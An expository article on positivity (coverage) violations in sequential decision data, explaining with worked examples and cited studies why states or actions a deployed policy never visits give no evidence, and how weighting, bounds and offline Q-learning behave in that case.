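# Positivity violations in sequential decision data: why states a deployed policy never visits yield no evidence

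## What positivity means when decisions come in sequence

Positivity requires that, in the data used to judge the effect of an action, the action had some chance of occurring in each situation where it would be taken. Statisticians also call this condition overlap or common support. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions earning rewards over time, usually speak of coverage. The condition is harder to meet for a sequence of decisions than for a single one, because each action also affects which situations come next, and so which situations the data can contain.

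### States, actions and the value of a policy

A cyclist rides to work every morning and keeps a log. Most days she follows the main road, but at the first junction she could turn onto a canal path. From the path she could cross a footbridge and then turn through a gate into a park. At the footbridge and at the gate, the usual alternative is to return to the main road.

The *state* is the situation in which she decides, here the junction she has reached and perhaps the weather. The *action* is the way she turns, and a state together with an action is a *state-action pair*. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go better. Here it can be minus the number of minutes she needs to reach the next junction. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the total reward it earns on average, so a policy with an average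 ride of 31 minutes has a value of −31. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding definitions for processes that never end, where each reward counts for a little less than the one before so that the sum stays finite.

Her habits are the *deployed policy*, the rule whose actions generate the data (often called the "behaviour policy" in reinforcement learning papers). The *target policy* is the rule whose value she wants to know or improve, such as "always go through the park". She could estimate that value by following the target policy for a few weeks and averaging the results, but estimating it is harder when she has only the log.

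### Why a perfect record of confounders is not enough

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for estimating an action's effect from such a log: *consistency*, *no unmeasured confounding* and *positivity*. Consistency means that the outcome logged after an action is the one that would have followed had somebody assigned that action. It fails if "canal path" sometimes means riding and sometimes means pushing the bicycle past roadworks. (Under consistency, the review also requires that one person's action not change another person's outcome.) No unmeasured confounding means that, among mornings with the same recorded circumstances, her choice of route is unrelated to how long either route would have taken. If rain slows her down on both routes and also keeps her on the main road, a log without the weather makes the canal path look faster than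 it is.

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when the distribution of the observable data, together with stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. Under the three conditions the average outcome of an action is identified, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write it as a weighted average:

E[Yᵃ] = Σ_z E[Y | A = a, Z = z] · Pr(Z = z)

Yᵃ is the outcome under action a, and z ranges over the combinations of confounder values, here wet and dry. We average the outcomes of those who chose action a within each group, then weight each average by the group's size.

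Suppose that the weather is the only confounder and that the log records it without error. It rains on 40 percent of mornings, and the cyclist never takes the canal path in the rain. On dry mornings the path takes 26 minutes. Its overall average is then 0.6 × 26 plus 0.4 × the average in rain, but the log has no rides from which to compute the average in rain. If the wet path takes 28 minutes, the overall average is 26.8; if it takes 45, the average is 33.6. A main road that averages 30 minutes would be slower than the path in the first case and faster in the second. In the formula, the term for rain is an average over an empty group, which is undefined, so she can't calculate the path's overall average from the log even though it records the only confounder.

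D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that recording more variables makes unmeasured confounding less plausible, but also makes overlap less plausible, because a rich enough record comes close to predicting the action perfectly. They show that if each of two actions has a probability of at least η whatever the circumstances, no method can predict the choice correctly more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. With η at 10 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent. So if someone can use the cyclist's log, with its notes on weather, meetings and tyre pressure, to guess her route correctly on 99 mornings in 100, her choices do not satisfy overlap at η = 10 percent. Tossing a coin at the junction would ensure both overlap and no unmeasured confounding, which is one reason for running randomised trials.

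### From one decision to a chain

For a single decision, positivity means that Pr(A = a | Z = z) > 0 for every action a under comparison and every group z that occurs in the population. For a sequence, the *history* takes the place of the group: everything on record up to the decision, earlier states and actions included. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, state the condition for medical treatments over time. Write π for the target policy and b for the deployed one. Then, for every history h that the target policy can produce,

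if π(a | h) > 0, then b(a | h) > 0.

The condition applies to each decision in turn, starting with the first. If the deployed policy sometimes takes each of the target policy's possible first actions, then every situation the target policy can reach by the second decision has some chance of appearing in the data. The same reasoning then applies to the third. Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, state the matching condition for whole histories. When all variables are discrete, every partial history possible under the target strategy must also be possible under the regime that produced the data.

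The probability of a particular ride is the product of the probabilities of her actions and of everything she does not control, such as red lights. Red lights are equally likely at a given junction whichever policy she follows, so their probabilities cancel when we divide the probability of the ride under the target policy by its probability under the deployed policy. The ratio is therefore the product of π(a | s) / b(a | s) over all the steps, as Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. If one link fails, its denominator is zero and the whole product becomes infinite, however well the later steps match.

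An early action that is never taken therefore removes from the log every state that can be reached only through it. If the cyclist never turns onto the canal path, her log contains no footbridge and no park gate. She might have been willing to try both directions at the footbridge, but she never gets there. A tree of ten successive two-way decisions has 1,023 decision points. An option that nobody takes at the first removes 511 of them, whereas an option that nobody takes at a single point in the last layer removes only one ending. The log has no blank rows for the missing states, so someone who checks it junction by junction finds one untried turn at the start and no sign of how much lay beyond it.

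### Visit frequencies and the coverage ratio

Positivity is hard to satisfy when it is defined over histories, because long histories seldom repeat. In a *Markov decision process*, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Histories that end in the same state can therefore be treated as the same, and a state is missing from the data only if the deployed policy rules out every path to it.

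In sequential decisions, positivity depends on how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Chen and colleagues define the visit frequency d^π(s, a) as the share of time that policy π spends at state s taking action a, with later visits discounted. For episodes of fixed length, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the undiscounted probability of visiting the pair at a given step. Under either definition, positivity requires d^b(s, a) > 0 wherever d^π(s, a) > 0, where b is the policy that collected the data.

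The *coverage ratio* of a pair, d^π(s, a) / d^b(s, a), is how many times as often the target policy visits it as the deployed policy does. Jiang and Xie count 0/0 as zero and any other division by zero as infinity, so a pair that the target policy never visits has a ratio of zero, and a pair that only the target policy visits has an infinite ratio. The largest ratio over all pairs, usually called the concentrability coefficient in the literature, measures how well a dataset suits a given target policy. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a value close to 1 means that the data come from something close to the target policy.

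An example from Jiang and Xie shows how much difference the Markov assumption makes. It has two actions and one state, which always leads back to itself. The deployed policy chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss at every step, and the target policy always takes the first action. Over 20 steps, the product of the action ratios is 2²⁰, a little over a million, because only about one logged sequence in a million matches the target throughout. The coverage ratio is only 2, because half of all logged steps show the first action. But if past actions affect what happens next, the coverage ratio overstates how well the data cover the target policy.

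In the theory of *offline learning*, which means learning from a fixed dataset with no further interaction, the important distinction is whether the ratio is finite or infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a two-part result from 2021 by Rashidinejad and colleagues: if the ratio for the best policy is finite, a number of samples proportional to it is enough to get close to that policy, and if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the deployed policy. The second part is best read as a worst-case statement, because a deployed policy that mixes two actions and omits a third still leaves data that show which of the two is better.

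### Zero probability and small probability

A *structural violation* occurs when a pair that the target policy needs has zero probability under the deployed policy. In a *practical violation*, the probability is above zero but so small that the available data contain few or no instances. Zivich and colleagues use the words deterministic and stochastic for much the same distinction. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives a clear example of a structural violation. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs. If every hospital follows that rule, pooling records from more hospitals adds only late arrivals who did not receive the drugs.

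Practical violations are easy to underestimate in a sequence because no single departure has to be very rare. Suppose that the cyclist departs from her usual route with a probability of 1 percent at each of the three points, whatever the weather. She then enters the park with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million rides on average. In 10,000 rides, she turns onto the canal path about a hundred times, crosses the footbridge about once, and almost certainly never enters the park.

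The chance that n rides include no visit to the park is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent after about three million rides (n ≈ ln 20 × 1,000,000), or some 8,200 years of daily commuting. A log of that length would contain three visits on average, too few to estimate reliably how long the park route takes. If the route required a fourth departure, she would need about 300 million rides. If any one of the probabilities is zero, their product is also zero, and no number of rides is enough.

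The data often cannot show which kind of violation is present. Zivich and colleagues construct a sample in which all 15 members of one group took the action. This sample could come from a population in which members of that group cannot avoid the action, or from one in which each has a 1 percent chance of avoiding it, since 15 such people would all take it about 86 percent of the time (0.99¹⁵). Telling the two apart requires knowing what led people to act as they did, such as a guideline, a law or a line of code.

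More data can fix only practical violations, and not always those. Zivich and colleagues note that with a continuous variable such as exact age, some combinations stay empty at any sample size. The usual remedy is *extrapolation*, which uses a statistical model to apply results from neighbouring cases to the empty ones. In *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Wang and Tom (2026) say that a sufficiently restrictive model can also stand in for positivity when treatments come in sequence. The answer is then only as reliable as the model's assumption about the unobserved cases.

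### The requirement depends on the question

The condition covers only what the target policy might do, so the same dataset can be adequate for one question and inadequate for another. Estimating what would happen if every patient received penicillin requires data on allergic patients who received it, but evaluating the plan "penicillin unless allergic" does not. D'Amour and colleagues similarly point out that estimating the average effect among people who received a treatment requires comparable untreated people, but does not require that everyone had a chance of treatment. By contrast, Wang and Tom seek the best of all possible treatment rules, so they assume that every available treatment has a positive probability after every possible history.

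Positivity is easiest to satisfy when the target policy is close to the deployed one. Wen and colleagues study records on PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Comparing "always treat" with "never treat" is difficult because some patients had little or no chance of following one of those policies. They therefore study policies that increase uptake from its current level. In one version, proposed by Edward Kennedy, the target policy multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen factor. A patient whose probability of treatment is zero keeps a probability of zero, so positivity holds by construction.

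The gain is large for the cyclist. "Always go through the park" has a coverage ratio of a million at the park gate. A policy that doubles the odds of each departure raises each of the three probabilities from 1 percent to about 1.98 percent, which brings the ratio at the gate below 8. She then learns the effect of straying slightly more often, which may not be what she wanted to know. She learns very little about the park, because she would still hardly ever go there.

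### From propensity scores to reinforcement learning

The modern form of positivity goes back to Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin's 1983 paper *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects*. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given a person's recorded characteristics, and positivity, also called overlap, requires it to lie strictly between 0 and 1. In 1986 James Robins extended causal inference to treatments that continue over time, where a patient's health influences the next treatment and is affected by earlier ones. His g-formula computes the outcome of a treatment strategy from observational records, and it requires positivity at every step.

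Reinforcement learning reached the same requirement largely independently of causal inference. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the two fields as having developed with almost no contact. Jiang and Xie trace the method of reweighting logged sequences by the product of action ratios to work by Precup and colleagues in 2000, and the coverage ratio to Munos in 2007. Early results often assumed a bound on the coverage ratio for all policies at once, which only very exploratory data can satisfy. Later work, including that of Rashidinejad and colleagues, requires the bound only for a single target policy. The two fields have since begun to share terms. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023), which studies rules for choosing medical measurements, lists "positivity for offline RL" among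 its assumptions and warns that this assumption may fail when the rule departs too far from what doctors do.

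## A treatment that is never given: proof that more data cannot help

The simplest structural violation is a treatment that nobody in the data received. Dawid and Constantinou give a two-stage example. Each patient has a baseline measurement L₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A doctor then withholds treatment (A = 0) or gives it (A = 1), and the outcome is L₂ = L₁ + A. The deployed policy never gives the treatment, while the target policy always does.

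An analyst who has only the data must find a rule that predicts the outcome from the baseline and the treatment. The rule L₂ = L₁ + A fits every record. So does the rule "L₂ equals L₁ without treatment and 0 with it", because no patient in the data received the treatment. Under the target policy, however, the second rule predicts the wrong outcome for every patient.

### Two worlds with the same data

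Each of the two rules could be the truth, so they describe two possible worlds:

| Baseline | Treatment | Outcome in World 1 | Outcome in World 2 | Probability in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Treating nobody gives an average outcome of 0.5 in both worlds. Treating everybody raises the average to 1.5 in World 1 and lowers it to 0 in World 2, so if higher outcomes are better, everybody should be treated in World 1 and nobody in World 2.

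To see why no dataset can separate the worlds, start with a single patient. The probability of one record is a product of three factors, where b is the deployed policy:

Pr(L₁) × b(A | L₁) × Pr(L₂ | L₁, A)

The first two factors are the same in both worlds. The third differs only for treated patients, and for them the second factor is zero. Every possible record therefore has the same probability in World 1 as in World 2.

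The probability of a dataset with n independent patients is the product of n such terms. For any dataset that can occur, this product is (1/2)ⁿ in both worlds. The *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data in World 1 divided by their probability in World 2, is therefore 1 however many patients there are.

An estimator turns a dataset into a number. The datasets have the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimates do too. The true values are 1.5 and 0, so no estimate can be within 0.7 of both. An estimator that is within 0.7 of the truth 90 percent of the time in World 1 can therefore be that close at most 10 percent of the time in World 2. No estimator can guarantee a success rate above 50 percent in both worlds, and tossing a coin to choose between 1.5 and 0 achieves 50 percent without any data.

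The proof also works for longer sequences. Everything after the first treatment, including later states and decisions, affects a record's probability only through factors that are multiplied by zero, the probability of giving that treatment. The two worlds can therefore differ in everything that happens after treatment, and every possible record still has the same probability in both. The patients don't have to be independent either. If doctors adjust their decisions to earlier results but still never treat, their decisions have the same probabilities in both worlds, so these probabilities cancel.

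### A million records and a prior of 0.3

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Suppose a doctor gives World 1 a probability of 0.3 and World 2 a probability of 0.7, so her prior odds are 0.3/0.7. Because the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and after a million records her probability for World 1 is still 0.3.

More data do help with a practical violation, but very slowly. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, constructs two worlds whose records differ only in rare episodes. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look alike. If it goes straight at the first step, it enters one lane in the first world and the other lane in the second. At later steps it can go straight or pass through a gate that puts it in a fixed lane, which erases the effect of the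 first step. At the end it receives a reward with probability 1/4 in one lane and 3/4 in the other.

The target policy always goes straight on, so its value depends entirely on that first step. The deployed policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, but an episode is informative only if it contains no gate. With 24 steps, about one episode in 22,000 is gate-free. The likelihood ratio is 3^S, where S is the number of gate-free episodes that ended with a reward minus the number that ended without one.

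Picking the right world with 90 percent reliability takes 43 logged episodes when there are 4 steps and 143,982 when there are 24. Each log contains about six gate-free episodes on average. Seven fresh episodes from the target policy would be enough for any number of steps. If the deployed policy never completed a gate-free episode, S would stay at zero and the likelihood ratio would stay at 3⁰ = 1, as it does for the treatment that nobody received.

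### When untreated patients do carry information

The Bayesian calculation assumes that learning about untreated patients does not change the doctor's opinion of the treatment. That assumption may be wrong. Suppose she thinks the recovery rate among untreated patients is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent. She also believes that the treatment mainly helps against severe disease, so she gives it a 50 percent chance of working if the rate is 20 percent and a 10 percent chance if it is 60 percent. Her overall probability that it works is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

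A few hundred records then show that 60 percent of untreated patients recover. Her probability falls from 0.3 to 0.1, although the log contains no treated patient, and stays there however many records follow. The data established the recovery rate, but the rest came from her belief about how that rate is related to the treatment's effect, which no untreated patient's record can confirm or refute. When statisticians say that such data contain "no evidence" about the treatment, they mean no evidence without an assumption that links the unseen outcomes to the seen ones.

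Some linking assumptions are mild. If the action is a dose on a continuous scale, any exact dose has probability zero, so positivity fails for every fixed dose a target policy might prescribe. Dawid and Constantinou point out that a model in which the average outcome changes continuously with the dose avoids this problem, because doses very close to the prescribed one occur.

Other assumptions require more information in the logs. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025), for example, uses earlier observations of the same people. A clinic might never give a certain drug to patients whose blood pressure is high today, but some of these patients had the same readings last month as patients who are eligible today and received the drug. *DOLCE* weights the records by the probability of treatment given last month's readings, which can be positive even when the probability given today's readings is zero.

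The method also needs a model that predicts outcomes. The model can be wrong, but its error may depend only on last month's readings and the drug, not on today's readings, a condition that Tamano calls *residual invariance*. Under this condition, an analyst can measure the error among eligible patients and correct for it among ineligible ones. The analyst cannot use the log to confirm that the condition holds for ineligible patients, because none of them took the drug. Structural models, such as an economist's model of how customers respond to prices, serve the same purpose with more detailed assumptions.

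### Inverse probability weighting

Analysts often evaluate a target policy without any model of the outcomes, by *inverse probability weighting*. If the deployed policy takes an action in 10 percent of cases and the target policy would take it in 50 percent, each logged instance counts five times. With π for the target policy, the estimate from n logged decisions is

(1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)] · rᵢ

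where sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the state, action and reward of decision i. In a sequence, the weight is the product of the ratios. If the log contains no unmeasured confounding and the analyst knows the probabilities, positivity makes the estimate correct on average.

An action with b = 0 would need an infinite weight, but it never appears in the log, so its weight is never computed. The estimator sums over the logged actions only and produces an ordinary-looking number. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that this estimate is off, on average, by exactly the reward the target policy would earn from the missing actions, as if each of them had a reward of zero.

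Suppose every episode ends with a return between 0 and 1. Under the target policy, 70 percent of episodes stay within covered states and have an average return of 0.6, while the other 30 percent enter uncovered states. The covered episodes contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to the policy's average return. The uncovered episodes contribute between 0 and 0.3, so the data are compatible with any average from 0.42 to 0.72. With more data, the weighted estimate converges to 0.42, and the usual confidence interval shrinks around the bottom of the range.

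The estimate is at the bottom of the range only because the scale starts at zero. If an analyst first subtracts 1 from every return, the covered part contributes 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.28. Adding the 1 back gives 0.72, the top of the range, from the same log. A common variant divides the original estimate by the average weight, here 0.7, to get 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. This amounts to assuming that uncovered episodes go as well as covered ones.

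A low average weight can also be a sign of missing actions. For single decisions, Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected weight equals 1 minus the probability that the target policy takes a missing action. An average weight of 0.7 in a large log therefore suggests that the target policy takes missing actions about 30 percent of the time. In a small log, the average may be low only because some rare actions with large weights have not appeared yet.

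### Learning from logs with missing actions

The bias does more harm when a program uses the weighted estimate to choose among many policies, because policies differ in how often they take actions missing from the data. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes missing actions 60 percent of the time and each earns −1, these actions account for −0.6 of its −0.7. The weighted estimate leaves them out, so the bad policy appears to be worth −0.1, the same as the good one. If it took missing actions slightly more often, it could appear better, even with unlimited data.

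Their 2020 experiments were the first systematic tests of this problem for single decisions. They used CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a set of credit-card transactions. For the images, a policy chooses a label and the log records the reward for that label only. The researchers set every action probability below 1 percent to zero and varied the deployed policy until about 80 percent of actions were missing. They could still measure the learned policies' true performance because the original datasets contain the information missing from the logs.

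Policies learned by plain weighting got worse as more actions went missing. On the credit-card data, they got even worse, by a large margin, when the researchers shifted the rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0], although this does not change which policy is best. Forbidding all missing actions removed the bias but also led to poor policies. The researchers suspect that the best action was often forbidden.

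Filling the gaps with predictions from a regression model worked better, especially when combined with weighting. But these methods did much worse when the researchers withheld some input features from the model. Filling the gaps with the worst possible reward, an idea that pessimistic learning methods develop further, usually did worse than using a good regression model.

The method that Sachdeva and colleagues recommend limits how much probability the learned policy may give to missing actions, and it requires no model of the outcomes. In practice it shifts all rewards by a constant before weighting them. This is the same operation that moved the estimate from 0.42 to 0.72, except that here the researchers tune the constant. On the images, accuracy fell from 88.4 percent with 43 percent of actions missing to 84.7 percent with 81 percent missing. The loss is small partly because nine of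 the ten labels are wrong for any image, and a reasonably well-trained deployed policy mostly omits wrong ones. A log that lacks the best actions would therefore be a harder test.

### Reporting a range

An analyst can also report the whole range of values that the data allow, which statisticians call *partial identification*. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split the value of a target policy into a part the data cover and a part they don't. They estimate the covered part by weighting. For the uncovered part, they first insert the lowest and the highest possible reward, following the economist Charles Manski's 1990 bounds.

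In the example, this gives a range from 0.42 to 0.72. A larger log makes the 0.42 more precise but leaves the width of the range at 0.3, which is the probability of the uncovered part times the difference between the highest and lowest reward. The range may still be enough for a decision. If the deployed policy earns 0.40, the target policy is better even at the bottom of the range. If the deployed policy earns 0.50, the range doesn't show which policy is better.

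A narrower range requires a further assumption. Khan and colleagues assume that the average outcome μ changes gradually from one case to another:

|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is the distance between two cases x₁ and x₂, and L is the fastest change the analyst considers possible. The condition applies to average outcomes, so two similar patients may still have very different individual outcomes.

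Suppose doctors give a treatment to patients up to the age of 70 but never to anyone older, and 60 percent of treated 70-year-olds recover. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, between 50 and 70 percent of 80-year-olds would recover if treated. If the uncovered 30 percent in the earlier example were all 80-year-olds, the value of the target policy would lie between 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57 and 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63. With a limit of two points per year, the range is 0.54 to 0.66. With a limit of six, the assumption no longer narrows the range, which is again 0.42 to 0.72.

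The calculation remains simple when there are many variables, because the bounds for each uncovered case come directly from the covered ones. Going through another uncovered case cannot narrow the range, since that path is never shorter than the direct distance. In two tests on partly simulated data, the ranges contained the true value and were narrower than those without the smoothness assumption.

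The limit L and the measure of distance both have to come from knowledge of the subject. An analyst can learn from records of younger patients that L is too low for them, but not whether recovery drops more steeply after 70, for example because older patients tolerate the drug badly. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the calculation with several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

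### Stopping at the first unsupported step

Khan and colleagues deal with single decisions. In a sequence, an uncovered action also leaves everything after it uncertain. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, therefore follow the target policy only until its first uncovered state-action pair. They leave out all rewards from that pair onwards, even if the policy would later return to covered states.

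Let T be the step, counted from zero, at which the policy first reaches an uncovered pair. Each later reward counts for less by a factor γ, and the scale is such that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the full value V and the value up to the stop are related by

V_stop ≤ V ≤ V_stop + E[γᵀ]

where E[γᵀ] is the average of γᵀ over episodes. With γ = 0.95, a policy that always reaches an uncovered pair at step 10 has an uncertainty of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If it gets as far as step 50, the uncertainty is only 0.08. An early gap in the data is much more expensive than a late one.

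To apply this, van der Laan and Kallus estimate how often the target policy visits each pair before it stops. Their algorithm improves the estimate in rounds, each of which moves the visits one step forward under the target policy and uses a trained classifier to remove those that fall outside the data.

In simulations with incomplete coverage and 10,000 training samples, the median error in the stopped value was 0.0067 with stopping, 0.315 for the same method without stopping, and 0.124 for a version that only capped large coverage ratios. The comparison somewhat favors stopping, because the other two versions are not designed to estimate the stopped value. But it indicates that capping large ratios, a common precaution, is a poor substitute for removing the unsupported part. When coverage was complete, stopping made little difference to accuracy.

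The method relies on the Markov assumption and on the classifier correctly identifying uncovered pairs. If the classifier labels an uncovered pair as covered, the lower bound can be too high. The upper bound also requires a known maximum reward.

### Certifying an improvement

Often we only need to know whether a new policy is better than the deployed one. In *The Certification Exponent*, Wang (2026) asks how many logged episodes are needed to certify that it is, while keeping the risk of a false certificate below δ in every environment that could have produced the log.

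Wang's procedure is a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each logged episode. If the new policy is no improvement, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. To limit the risk of a false certificate to 5 percent, the procedure issues a certificate once the wealth reaches 20 units.

The expected number of episodes is at least log(1/δ) / K*, where K* measures how far the log's distribution is from the nearest distribution that could arise if the new policy were no better. In one test with full coverage, the median number of episodes was 440 and the lower bound was 334.

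Wang assigns the lowest possible reward, here zero, to actions missing from the log. An improvement can be certified only if the new policy still beats the deployed one under this assumption. In the running example, the new policy then scores 0.42. If the deployed policy earns 0.40, a long enough log will certify the improvement. If it earns 0.50, no log will, even if the new policy is really worth 0.65, because exactly the same log could come from a world where the uncovered episodes return nothing and the new policy is worse. In that case, the distance K* is zero and the required number of episodes is infinite.

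Wang generated 40 random problems with missing actions and found that certification was impossible in 26 of them. The new policy was better in 18 of those 26 and in all of the other 14, so the strict standard missed 18 of the 32 improvements. These problems are artificial, and the proportion in real logs could be very different. The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the probability of every logged action and the lowest possible reward, and that the episodes are independent draws from an environment that does not change.

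An extra assumption about the environment can reduce the number of episodes needed for certification, and Wang calculates how much it raises the risk of a false certificate if the assumption is wrong. If an assumption halves the number of episodes needed at a risk of 1 percent, that risk rises to about 10 percent (the square root of 0.01) in the least favourable environment where the assumption is false. The risk is highest when actions are missing from the log and certification would be impossible without the assumption. In that case, an environment where the new policy is no better can produce the same log, and a false certificate is exactly as likely there as a correct one is where the assumption holds.

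## Learning from a fixed dataset: invented values for actions never tried

Inverse probability weighting leaves actions missing from the log out of the sum. Many learning algorithms instead estimate a value for every action and choose the one with the highest estimate. For an action that nobody tried, the estimate comes from a starting guess or a neural network trained on other actions. If that estimate is too high, the algorithm can recommend the action, and offline learning collects no new data that could correct the mistake.

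### Q-learning

The best-known algorithm of this kind is *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward, discounted by γ per step, from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. The data are records of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and each record changes one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

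The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the value in brackets. That value contains another estimate, and using one estimate to update another is called *bootstrapping*.

The deployed policy does not appear in the formula, so Q-learning can in principle find the best policy from data that a different policy collected. The proof assumes that every possible transition keeps appearing in the data. If some never appear, the r in the bracket still comes from an action somebody took, but the maximum also includes actions that nobody took in s′.

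### A starting guess that no record corrects

Suppose that state 1 has a single action, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2. In state 2, the logged action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A second action would give a reward of −10 and also end the episode, but it never appears in the log. Its estimated value starts at 5, and γ is 0.9.

The records bring the estimate for the logged action to 1. The estimate for the unlogged action stays at 5 because no record updates it. State 1 therefore gets a value of 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5. The learned policy takes the unlogged action and earns 0.9 × (−10) = −9, measured from state 1. The logged action would have earned 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

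The data for state 1 are complete, but its value is still wrong, because bootstrapping carries the error backwards. A state ten steps before state 2 would get a value of about 1.74 instead of 0.35.

More records of the same kind don't help. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a different problem, in which every unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its starting guess. A starting guess of 0 would avoid the mistake here, but it would also be too high if the logged action gave a reward of −1.

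A learner that could act would try the second action, receive −10 and, with α = 0.5, lower its estimate from 5 to −2.5. After this one attempt, it would rate the logged action higher.

### Extrapolation error

Most practical problems have too many states for a table of separate estimates, so researchers train a neural network to predict Q from the state and the action. The network also produces values for state-action pairs that are not in the data, based on what it learned from other pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues call the errors in these values *extrapolation error*.

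Even if these errors do not make the estimates too high on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high. Suppose five unlogged actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest of the five is then too high in 31 cases out of 32.

Extrapolation error can also affect state-action pairs that are in the data. If a pair appears only a few times, its recorded outcomes may not be typical. Training also gives most weight to the pairs that appear most often, so the network can be inaccurate at pairs that are rare in the data but common under the learned policy.

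Fujimoto and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, using DDPG, an algorithm that adapts Q-learning to continuous actions by training a second network to choose them. They trained agents on three datasets without letting them act. Each dataset came from a million steps of another agent's experience. For the first, they recorded the other agent's entire training and added strong random noise to its actions to get wide coverage. For the second, both agents trained at the same time on the same records, but only the agent collecting the data chose the actions. The third came from a fully trained agent.

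In all three cases, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the second dataset, the gap was large in every trial. The third result is perhaps the most surprising, because copying the expert would have worked. Instead, the agent soon switched to actions that the expert did not take and whose values it overestimated.

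*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on several Atari games, with data from a single policy. The standard algorithms of the time did worse than both that policy and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) trained online.

### The passive learner

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney studied the causes in more detail in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their design follows a 1963 experiment by psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the active animal developed normal vision.

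Ostrovski and colleagues trained two agents with the same network architecture and the same learning algorithm, a refined form of DQN. One agent, called the active agent, played an Atari game, and both agents trained on the records of its play in the same order. Their networks differed only in their random starting weights. Training lasted 200 rounds of a million steps each, and after each round the researchers had both agents play separately to measure their performance.

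Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Halfway through training, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75 percent of the states in the data. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training continued.

Bootstrapping was not the main cause of the passive agent's failure. In one test, the researchers computed the passive agent's update targets with the active agent's values, so both networks trained towards the same numbers. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still didn't learn to play well except in the easiest games.

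Coverage mattered much more. The active agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. When it acted randomly more often, the passive agent's performance came closer to the active agent's. The game also sometimes repeated the previous action at random, but this made little difference. When 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between the agents shrank substantially, and with half it vanished. A modest amount helped this much because the passive agent's own play tested exactly the actions it overestimated.

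In a harder test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained active agent. The researchers then froze the active agent and continued to train the copy on the frozen agent's records. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy only learned to predict the recorded returns, without any maximum or bootstrapping. Its predictions were accurate for the actions that the frozen agent usually took, but its errors for rare actions were large enough to ruin the policy that chose the action with the highest prediction.

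The network also contributed to the gap between the two agents. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training doesn't explain the gap. On simpler control tasks, the gap was smaller for wider networks and larger for deeper ones. When the two agents shared all layers except the last, which is linear, the passive agent did as well as the active one.

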